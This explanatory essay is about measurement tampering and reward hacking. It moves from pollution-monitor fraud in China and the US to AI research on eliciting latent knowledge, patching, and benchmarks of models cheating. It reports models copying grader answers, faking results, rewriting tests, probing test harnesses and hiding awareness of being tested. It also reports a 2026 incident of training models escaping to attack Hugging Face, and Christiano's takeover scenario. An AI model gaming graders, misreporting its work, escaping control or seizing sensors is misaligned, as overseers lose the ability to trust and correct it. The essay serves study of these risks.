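Suppose the factory again has 10 at stake, and faking the readings of one sensor costs it c. If the sensors are independent, faking one doesn't help with the next, so fooling n of them costs nc. At c = 3, fooling three sensors costs 9, which still leaves the factory a profit of 1. A fourth sensor raises the cost to 12, and the factory is better off reporting the truth.

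The owner therefore needs more than 10 ÷ c sensors, and this number rises as records become easier for the agent to falsify. To deter an AI system for which c is 0.1, the owner would need more than 100.

Each fake also carries a risk of discovery. If somebody has a 10% chance of noticing any one fake, the factory has a 90% chance of getting away with one but only a 35% chance of getting away with ten.

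These calculations fail if the sensors share a weak point. Suppose all of them send their readings through one network, and taking over the network costs 5. The factory will choose the cheaper method, so the fraud costs

min(nc, 5).

At c = 3, fooling one sensor costs 3, fooling two costs 5, and fooling a hundred still costs 5. With 10 at stake, no number of sensors on that network will deter the fraud. If the factory built the sensors or wrote their software, it may not have to break in, because it could include a hidden way to change the readings. Fooling a thousand sensors would then cost about as much as fooling one.

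### False, incomplete and unreadable records

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) studies AI systems that tamper with several measurements at once, producing false readings that make an outcome look good when it isn't. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing unit tests might alter the tests instead of finishing the program.

Accurate readings can also leave out something important. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991, using an agent who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. A stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may neglect whatever the test leaves out. Similarly, a factory owner who pays workers by a perfect count of finished goods could get more goods that break sooner. Holmström and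 Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be better than a reward based on an accurate but partial measure.

Even true and complete readings are of little use if nobody can interpret them. A camera can record every movement of a robot, and an engineer may still not understand what the robot is doing or why. A second camera would add another recording that the engineer can't interpret. A more secure network would make tampering harder, but it wouldn't make the recordings easier to interpret.

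### Automatic air monitors in China

China's air monitors show how much a government can gain by preventing officials from editing the readings. City environmental bureaus used to collect air readings and send them to the central government, which did not check them but judged city leaders partly on air quality. Officials therefore had a reason to leave out the worst days or write down lower numbers. The central government then connected the stations to a system that sent readings to Beijing in real time and published them hourly. Most of the cities for which earlier readings exist switched at deadlines in January 2013 and January 2014.

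Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10 (small airborne particles) immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or about 35% of the average level after the switch, and the increase lasted. Satellite measurements of haze and independent readings from US consulates in five cities did not change at the switch.

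The switch did not involve new equipment for measuring PM10, so better instruments cannot explain the increase. The government also began to require more hours of data per day, but Greenstone and colleagues found that this could not explain the increase either. The most likely explanation is that officials had been underreporting pollution. Of 74 cities analyzed separately, 33 showed a statistically significant increase.

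Officials had mainly falsified the figure that affected their careers, PM10, which determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide, which rarely affected the index, rose by only 6% at the switch, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

The new system also compared each station's readings with its neighbours' and raised an alert when they disagreed. An official who wanted to falsify one station's readings without attracting attention might now have to falsify several.

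### Capturing the company that runs the monitors

Automation made it harder to edit the numbers, but cities still operated the stations and could interfere with the air that reached them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials who sprayed water near the sensors. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low.

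In 2016 the central government handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private companies. It chose the companies, paid them itself and gave each one cities in several distant provinces to keep it from becoming close to local officials. These precautions were sensible and similar to the changes that had made auditors in Gujarat more truthful, but they did not stop a city from hiring its monitoring company for other work.

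Before the reform, the chance that a city had signed a contract with a given company in any quarter was 12.5%. After the reform, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points for the company that ran the city's own monitors, relative to the other five companies. The increase came mainly from cities whose Communist Party secretary was still young enough to be promoted.

After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3% to 5% less pollution, while satellite estimates showed no significant change. Fisman and colleagues have no direct evidence of a bargain, and the two sides would not have needed to discuss one. The contracts still fit Tirole's account of side payments, most of which he expects to be something other than cash.

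After signing, cities also penalised factories 30 to 45 kilometres from a station more often, but not factories within 15 kilometres, which tended to be larger and dirtier. Accurate readings would have given officials a reason to focus on the closest factories, but a city assured of favourable readings could leave its biggest employers alone.

The later underreporting seems to have been much smaller than before automation. The comparison is rough because the jump of about 35% and the fall of 3% to 5% come from different periods and methods. Still, it suggests that automatic monitoring kept most of its benefit even where cities had won over the companies.

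### Power plants under an easy limit and a hard one

Satellites can check individual polluters as well as cities. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared satellite data with the hourly sulphur dioxide readings that meters inside power-plant chimneys upload automatically. In July 2014 the legal limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most regions, and to 50 in the "key regions", which were more polluted and more populous.

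A satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in an area and can't separate one plant's emissions from its neighbour's. The researchers had meter data for 256 plants but could use only 35 for the comparison, each of which accounted for at least half of the power-generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

| | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in chimney readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
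| Other regions | 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Key regions | 50 | −50.9% | +0.4% |

These are logarithmic changes, which overstate large falls, so the 50.9% is about 40% in ordinary terms. Outside the key regions, both sources showed that pollution had fallen. The two falls were almost identical, at about 27% each, when the researchers kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity. In the key regions, the satellite data showed no improvement.

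The estimate for the key regions relies on only 190 monthly observations and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. But if satellite readings there had followed the meters as closely as they did elsewhere, they would have fallen by about a third, which is outside that margin.

Karplus and colleagues think that some plants in the key regions may have falsified readings or left out bad ones. Plants may instead have moved production to boilers whose chimneys had no meter. In that case the readings would be true but incomplete, and the government would need more meters instead of more secure ones. A rise in pollution from other nearby industries is a less likely explanation, since the meters at those factories showed no significant change.

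The same kind of meter therefore seems to have worked where the limit was fairly easy to meet and failed where it was hard. A stricter limit increases what a plant can gain from a false reading without making the reading harder to falsify. Falsifying data was also relatively safe in China, because the penalties for it had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. Even so, plants in the key regions reported emissions above the new limit about half the time, so manipulation was far from universal.

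### Cleaner air on the days that count

In the United States, many air monitors operate only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare days when these monitors were on with days when they were off. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when its air had recently been good.

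The gap is hard to explain without the monitoring schedule, because little else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle. Zou also found no gap around sites that took measurements every day, and the gap at other sites disappeared after the monitor was retired.

The air really was cleaner on monitored days, and the monitors measured it correctly, so nobody had to falsify the readings. Local governments may have helped to arrange this, since they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings on those days, asking residents to pollute less. But a regulator who treats those days as typical will underestimate average pollution, by about 6% while the gap between monitored and unmonitored days is 7%.

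Daily measurement would close the gap, but it would cost more. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year if it measured one day in six and $41,000 if it measured every day. Switching the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule to daily measurement would add about $12 million a year to the $48 million already spent on the network. A random schedule would also prevent polluters from preparing for the monitored days, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle because it is easier to administer.

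In all these studies, satellites gave the researchers a separate record of air pollution, which the polluters did not control and had no reason to manipulate. The satellites were much less precise than ground instruments, but they had the advantage that no regulator rewarded or punished anyone for their readings. If governments began to do so, polluters would have a reason to look for weaknesses. For example, the satellite Zou used passed over only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning.

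### When a system plans around the sensors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, studies a version of the problem in which an AI system can predict what every sensor will show. Its first report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. Developers train a model, the predictor, to forecast what the vault's cameras will record after any sequence of actions. They then search for actions for which it forecasts good footage, such as a clear picture of the diamond in its place.

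One plan might stop a thief at the door, while another might let the thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. If both plans lead to the same picture, they get the same score, which gives the search no basis for choosing the one that protects the diamond. Adding a second camera rules out the photograph, but the search may then find a plan that fakes both images.

The predictor may still contain the missing information. To forecast the picture correctly in the second plan, it probably has to represent the photograph somewhere in its internal calculations. ARC proposed training another component, a reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

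People would train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. The reporter could learn either to translate what the predictor represents or to work out what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both methods give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly, so both score perfectly in training. They differ only when the cameras show a fake that fools people, which means people cannot label those cases correctly. ARC considered many ways to steer training towards the honest reporter, but for each one found a situation where that approach could fail.

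Another idea is to keep one sensor out of the planning and use it only as a check. The discussion of *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a reply to ARC's report, adds that this works best if the hidden sensor records a different kind of data and if fooling the visible sensors doesn't help fool it. A hidden camera would be a poor choice if the photograph also blocks its view, but a scale under the diamond might work. Each additional sensor in the factory cost another c because of this same independence.

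### An impostor that passes every test

The reporter can translate only information that the predictor contains in a usable form. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether a predictor could correctly forecast both real and faked success without containing any practical way to tell them apart.

The closest example it gives comes from prime numbers. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a, multiplying n copies of a together, and dividing the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Almost all non-primes fail the test, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a. A search for numbers that pass this test and also have some property that is rare among primes could easily return a non-prime like 561. Similarly, a search for plans that produce good readings could return one that fakes success, especially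 when real success is hard to achieve.

A better test shows that 561 is not prime. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only numbers below it whose squares leave a remainder of 1. But there is no obvious way to derive the better test from the Fermat test, and ARC notes that mathematicians did not have a better test until the 1970s. A predictor might similarly learn the equivalent of the Fermat test and nothing better. The reporter would then have nothing to translate, and researchers would not find the answer in the predictor's internal calculations.

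ARC knows of no clear case in which two different causes produce the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart. Even so, it estimated only about a 20% chance that some general mathematical rule guarantees such a method and is strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

If there is no such rule, one of ARC's alternatives is to make tampering harder than the real task. People could install many redundant sensors and use AI systems to help find their weaknesses. They could reject any plan whose results tampering might explain, without having to prove that tampering had occurred. ARC has two main worries about this approach. All the readings end up as data in a computer, so whoever controls the computer can rewrite them. The arrangement would also be unstable, because the most capable systems would tamper with the sensors if they could, and only the strength of the defences would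 prevent it.

### Reading models' internal states in 2026

ARC has not solved the problem it described in 2021. One of its researchers, giving his own views in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, explains that ARC now concentrates on using a model's internal structure to estimate how often it would behave catastrophically, without waiting for it to do so. Detecting results that look good for the wrong reasons would help against reward hacking, but this work is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has yet managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

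More practical methods have made progress. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. The post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, which accompanied the 2023 work on tampering, reports that probes could sometimes distinguish real successes from tampering that made every measurement look positive. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. These encouraging results suggest that current models often contain the information that ARC feared might be missing. But researchers can confirm what such a signal means only by comparing it with cheating they already know how to recognise.

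Other tools translate internal activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe a pattern of activity in words and a second to reconstruct the pattern from the description. More accurate reconstructions score higher. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it, which an auditor reading only its answers would have missed.

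The score rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward a true description, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Both translating models also start as copies of the model being examined. They may therefore share some of its blind spots, as an auditor built on the agent's own model can.

The need for such tools is growing because a model's written reasoning, which is much easier to monitor, may be becoming less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

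Lindsey's December 2026 update also explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. Lindsey's team now helps to investigate incidents in which AI systems used cyber exploits against real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, since the explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" at the time. The team also considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

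## Experiments on patched rewards in AI training

A monitor can alert developers that a model is cheating, but they still have to patch whatever allowed the cheating to earn reward. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested patching in a simulation, adding a patch after every exploit the model found.

### A patch after every exploit

Liu and colleagues built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reproduce real regulations as they stood before their known loopholes were closed, including rules on drug patents, share sales by company insiders and airline tickets. The researchers invented the other 40. Half of those place a loophole in a realistic institution, and the other half move the same loopholes to fictional worlds.

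The model in training was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight language model, which worked on one rule system at a time. Each round had four steps:

1. Qwen read the rules, the scoring system and all the patches so far, and wrote six plans for scoring well. Nobody told it to look for loopholes.
2. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acted as the simulator. It translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out their consequences and added up the points. Qwen could not see the list or the rules that determined the consequences.
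3. Training made plans with above-average rewards more likely.
4. Gemini wrote a patch in ordinary language against each successful exploit, and the patch joined the rules for the next round.

A plan that broke any patch earned nothing. Every other plan earned

reward = η + q,

where η was 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it did not, and q ranked its points against the round's other plans on a scale from 0 to 1. The scoring system itself never changed. In the airline case, a traveller got one point for every dollar saved and 50 for arriving, however many patches had accumulated.

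After ten rounds, Qwen had rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that institutions later closed in the 32 real regulations. Four other open-weight models rediscovered between 46% and 52%. Qwen's exploits were mostly realistic, since 91% of them matched a real patch.

Qwen had much of this ability before training. When it wrote the same number of plans in one go, without training or patches, it found 54% of the loopholes. When it saw the growing list of patches but was not trained, it found only 43%. The patches seem to have held Qwen back only when it was not learning from rewards.

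In the made-up systems, however, the trained model found about 52% of the loopholes, no more than the best method without training. Liu and colleagues think this is because each of those systems has one main loophole, so there is little left to find once a patch closes it. Qwen may have read about some of the real loopholes before the experiment, since news reports and legal documents describe them. It could not have read about the made-up systems, so memory is unlikely to explain everything it found.

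### Larger penalties and longer runs

The scoring systems also deducted points for bad outcomes. On the simulated social media platform, for example, the deduction for a suspended account was 100 points. Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by factors from 0 to 20. Larger deductions delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed how many loopholes the model eventually found. Even at 20 times the original deduction, it found most of them.

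One likely reason is that a penalty does not lower the reward for a plan that avoids the penalised outcome, just as a fine does not deter a factory that nobody will catch. But the design of the reward also weakened the test. Because q depended only on a plan's rank, even a huge deduction could only move a plan to last place in its round. A reward that subtracted the whole penalty might have deterred more.

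Other changes to the training did little better. On three of the real regulations, the model without any defence found 70% of the loopholes. The most effective defence, which made the model's writing less random, reduced this to 57%, but it did so by making the model try less varied plans.

The researchers then extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five of the real regulations.

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score (the first is 0) | Plans that passed in the last round |
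|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

New loopholes kept accumulating throughout, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the contest between exploits and patches does not settle down. But the table also has evidence for patching. Three of the five runs reached their best score by round 12, and by the end the patches blocked every plan in four of the five. The model kept finding exploits, but most gained it less than the early ones had. However, a rule book with 58 extra prohibitions could block honest plans too.

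Liu and colleagues attribute the continued exploitation to the content of the patches, many of which prohibited the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism in place. In the drug patent and credit card runs, later plans used the same trick, reworded so that it seemed to comply with the patches.

The airline rules show the difference between banning a trick by name and removing the reason for it. A flight from A to C with a change at B sometimes costs less than a flight from A to B, so a traveller going to B can buy the longer trip and get off there. Qwen's plan combined this trick with advice to take only carry-on luggage, since checked bags would go on to C, and to keep frequent flyer accounts away from such bookings. If an airline banned "hidden-city tickets", as the practice is usually called, a plan could recommend "flexible multi-segment routing" instead. If the airline made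 sure that the longer trip never cost less, travellers would have no reason to use the trick, whatever it was called.

Some of the patches did address mechanisms. In the drug patent case, the earliest patches matched first a 2003 US law that limited how often a company could delay a cheaper competitor, and then a 2013 Supreme Court ruling on paying competitors to stay out of the market. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the same process to look for loopholes in a rule before it takes effect, with human experts checking the results.

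All of this happened in a simulation, in which Gemini scored the plans, wrote the patches and judged whether an exploit matched a real loophole. People who checked samples of its work accepted 90% of its readings of the plans and agreed with 93 of 100 of its judgments about matches. Qwen could barely predict which of two plans Gemini would score higher, which suggests that Qwen was exploiting the rules rather than preferences in Gemini's scoring. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage.

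The simulation probably exaggerates the weakness of patches in one way, because a human regulator who saw the same exploit return in new words could redesign the scoring system, which Gemini could not do. But it probably also understates that weakness, because it patched each exploit in the round after it appeared. Real developers first have to notice the exploit, which is harder when nobody can judge the outcome.

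### Hardening the tests

Developers can also patch the measurement behind a reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on office-style computing tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, but the environment also offered shortcuts of the kind found in ordinary AI tests.

One task was to extract certain records from a large log file, which took about eight steps to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a list of the answers in the grader's folder and copied them out in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. The program that would check its submission never opened the trained model. After reading that program, DeepSeek-R1-Zero submitted an empty file along with plausible results it had made up.

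The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, used an exploit in 0.6% of runs. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

Thaman then hardened the environment by removing files that contained answers, moving the grader out of the agent's reach, recomputing intermediate steps to check them, and randomising some values so that an agent could not invent them. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, a relative drop of 88%. The models still completed about as many tasks as before.

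Each measure on its own cut exploits by 20% to 42%. If the four had worked independently, the remaining rate would have been about 1.3%. The actual rate was lower, perhaps because an agent that lost one shortcut could no longer switch to another.

This is the best evidence here that patches work, and most of the patches were simple. But Thaman tested finished models, which had no opportunity to learn ways around the changes, whereas SocioHack's model kept training after every patch. The 88% cut therefore shows how well hardening stops the exploits a model already tends to use, but it is little evidence of what further training in the hardened environment would produce. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models get better at finding subtle exploits, unless the tests improve as well.

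### When honest work pays too little

Thaman also gave the models harder versions of the same tasks, with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 steps, up from 12, while the available shortcuts stayed the same. All 13 models cheated more often. The rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and the two Claude models that had not cheated on the original tasks did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs. Chance could explain those last two increases, but not the rise across all the models.

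The rates for easier tasks in this comparison come from the environment before hardening. The results therefore show that difficulty makes cheating more attractive, but not that exploits return after developers close them.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed the same pressure during training. They trained two small models on programming problems and deliberately let the models rewrite the tests that checked their answers, without suggesting it. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for running and another 3 for passing all the tests.

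Both models tried to cheat from the start by rewriting the tests, but their own programs failed the new tests. After about ten training steps they mostly stopped cheating and tried to solve the problems honestly, but they could not solve many. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with lines that printed a message and checked nothing. Successful cheating dominated the rest of the training. The pattern appeared in all five repetitions for each model.

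The early failures had much the same effect as a patch, because cheating stopped earning reward for a while. Whether the models went back to cheating depended on how much reward they could earn from honest work. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, one model kept solving them and never went back to cheating, but the other solved fewer and went back to it. The researchers also limited how many correct answers per step could count towards training. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating.

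These are very small models, and a developer could prevent this exploit by not letting a model edit its own tests. But the experiment suggests that a patch works better when the model can earn a reward by doing the task. If developers patch an exploit on a task the model cannot do, the model's best remaining option may be to look for another exploit.

### Cheating that moves elsewhere

Blocking one way of cheating can also lead agents to another. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity puzzles whose solutions were available online. Instructions not to cheat, with a list of prohibited behaviour and a warning of automatic failure, reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the system that ran the test, and four models cheated more under some of the instructions. The study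 changed only the models' instructions, not their rewards, so it tested a much weaker kind of patch.

Developers have seen similar shifts in training. According to Rogero, when the team behind Qwen blocked its agents from certain actions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

In a more serious case in 2026, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal system for managing software for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the models' access, patched the weaknesses they had used and continued training. Days later, the models found a new way to send messages through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models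 and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set.

Rogero argues that by training the models while their hacking succeeded, OpenAI reinforced a general habit of working together to find exploits. The patches could remove the exploits but could not undo what the models had already learned. This is a single incident without a comparison group, so nobody can say what the models would have done if OpenAI had found the problem sooner. But unlike the experiments, it involved a leading developer's own models, and the first patch worked for only a few days.

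Agents can also copy a cheat from one another after a reviewer has caught it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In another experiment, 33% of agents cheated with nothing to copy, so some of the 34% might have cheated anyway.

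The effect also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. The agents were not being trained, so no reward had changed them. A developer who rejects a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it may encourage them to use it.

### What a model learns from a flawed grader

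Whether a patch lasts depends on what the model learned from the exploit. If it learned a single trick, a patch can make that trick useless, but if it learned to look for whatever the grader rewards, it will try something else.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) shows that a model can learn the second lesson. The researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47. The model also exploited the other five. These behaviours are connected only by the belief that reward models favour them, so the model had apparently learned to aim for a high score. Correcting the 47 errors would have left it with a reason to exploit the rest.

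The researchers induced this deliberately. They gave the model a list of errors that ordinary training would not provide, and trained it never to admit the reason for its behavior. The result shows that a model can develop such a general aim, but not how often this happens on its own.

More ordinary training also provides some evidence. Rogero describes work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward, then tested which it followed when they conflicted. As training went on, o3 increasingly favoured the grader. In SocioHack, the best version of the model trained only on real regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in the made-up systems than models trained on those systems directly. It had presumably learned something about finding loopholes in general.

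Learning to exploit a grader may also make a model behave worse elsewhere. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Rogero reports that these models became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained them to do so. Further training on human ratings removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

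A better remedy was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. This does not correct the flawed reward, so the model may still cheat. But it is then following instructions, and the cheating is less likely to lead to other misconduct. Developers can also still see which tests the model can exploit. Rogero notes that researchers do not understand well why this works, that others have found gaps in it, and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it as one defence among several.

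In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the effect on models that anyone can download. They trained four models on difficult programming problems with three exploits built in. One exploit let a program end the test early and report success. In one version of the experiment, they described the exploits and asked the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 made-up documents that mentioned the exploits.

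The models usually learned to cheat when the prompt described the exploits, even though it asked them not to cheat. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's two open models did. The cheating spread inconsistently to other misconduct. Across all the tests, the Olmo models that had learned from documents misbehaved 6% to 13% of the time. Most of this misconduct came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one model did 65% of the time.

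Golechha and colleagues also trained the same models with the exploits disabled. The larger Olmo model behaved significantly worse when it could cheat, which supports closing loopholes before training begins. The difference was less clear for the smaller Olmo model. In two of the four models, the documents increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning, so cheating cannot be the only cause. The effect Anthropic reported therefore seems real for some models, but its size depends on the model and the training.

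Developers could instead try to punish cheating whenever a monitor finds it, but penalising detected misconduct can teach a model to conceal it.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

The newest models from some developers rarely cheat on at least one independent test. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, one of which measures reward hacking in 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

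The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with other figures from the same test that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
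| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The range suggests that developers can train a capable model without it cheating frequently. The figures do not show how the best developers achieved their low rates, which could reflect better rewards, harder tests, other kinds of training or some combination. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, so a model is less likely to have learned to behave well only on these tasks.

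Other tests were less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks earlier in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In Kouremetis's test, models given no special instructions cheated in 37% of their apparent successes.

The tests differ in their models, tasks and definitions of cheating, so the rates are not directly comparable. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% on Thaman's tasks and Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% on Gray Swan's are not evidence that Anthropic's models have got worse. Each rate also counts only the cheating that the test's designers knew how to detect, so Thaman describes his figures as lower bounds.

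## Why patches may fail once people cannot judge results

Developers cannot patch cheating that they do not know how to detect. In Christiano's story, the undetected cheating eventually matters more than everything the patches have fixed. His argument has four premises:

1. AI systems' work becomes too hard for people to judge, so people train the systems on how the results look in hindsight.
2. Each patch corrects only what somebody noticed.
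3. The world keeps getting harder to understand, so people notice less of what goes wrong.
4. AI systems build the new sensors and auditors, and training has taught those systems to avoid bad reports.

If all of this is true, patches remove only the frauds that people can discover. A capable enough system can then guarantee itself a good score by taking control of the sensors, the records, and anyone who might correct them.

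### How the story ends

After the early repairs, the automated economy keeps growing. Factories mostly make parts for other factories. AI research produces machines that people can check only by experiment, and academics study these machines instead of designing their own. Chief executives sound well informed because AI assistants supply their talking points.

Many people find this frightening. They could still shut everything down while experts worked out what was going on, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can show it good forecasts of how that would happen. Life is also improving, with beautiful new homes and excellent products, so the harm is unclear.

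Then drones start to steal, kidnap and extort, and nobody can trace them to an owner. New regulations solve the problem by making attacks traceable. People know only that there are many more cameras and some complicated bookkeeping, and that the attacks have stopped. This is the factory's patch on a global scale, because any AI system that harms people is now likely to get a lower score. People judge international treaties the same way, taking the absence of deaths as evidence that the treaties work. One reader of the story asked how people would even know that nobody was dying, since they already depend on news sources for that information.

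For a while, AI watchdogs explain real dangers in terms people can follow, and people act on the warnings. Later, nobody can tell a real warning from an invented one. Some AI auditors always report that there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way anyone understands. An auditor that always reports a problem is as useless as one that never does, because if 1% of factories are dangerous, then 1% of the factories it flags are dangerous. When people take a factory apart, they find huge numbers of incomprehensible robots and can't tell whether it was making consumer goods or weapons.

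The systems predict and avoid anything that would show up on camera, so no visible disaster occurs. The final failure does not appear in any report. AI systems plant weaknesses in sensors, disrupt communications and destroy some sensors too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres and replace the training data with endless good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano thought the systems would most likely either kill everyone incidentally while taking over the sensors, or set aside a tiny share of their resources to keep people happy but powerless.

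### Why patches leave the best-hidden frauds

A simple calculation shows how penalties can reduce fraud and also make it harder to find. Suppose honest work earns a system nothing extra, while a fraud gains 10 if nobody discovers it and costs 90 if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is q, the fraud earns on average

10(1 − q) − 90q = 10 − 100q.

The fraud therefore brings an average gain whenever the chance of discovery, q, is below 10%. Raising the loss from discovery to 990 changes the average to 10 − 1,000q, which is positive only when q is below 1%.

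Suppose the system could commit 100 frauds, with chances of discovery spread evenly from 0.5% to 99.5%. The table shows which are worth committing.

| Cost of discovery | Frauds that pay | Their average chance of discovery | Expected discoveries if the system tries each once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 990 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 |

The heavier penalty removes nine of the ten frauds. But discoveries fall by 99%, so an owner who counted them to measure fraud would think it had fallen to a hundredth of its old level, when it had fallen to a tenth. The owner also has fewer chances to learn what needs patching.

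A more capable system can undo the improvement by thinking of more frauds. If it finds 10,000 with the same spread of chances of discovery, 100 of them pay even at the higher cost. Frauds also start to pay again as the world gets harder to understand. If every chance of discovery halves, 20 of the original 100 frauds pay at a cost of 90, and the owner has to raise the cost to 190 to bring that number back to 10.

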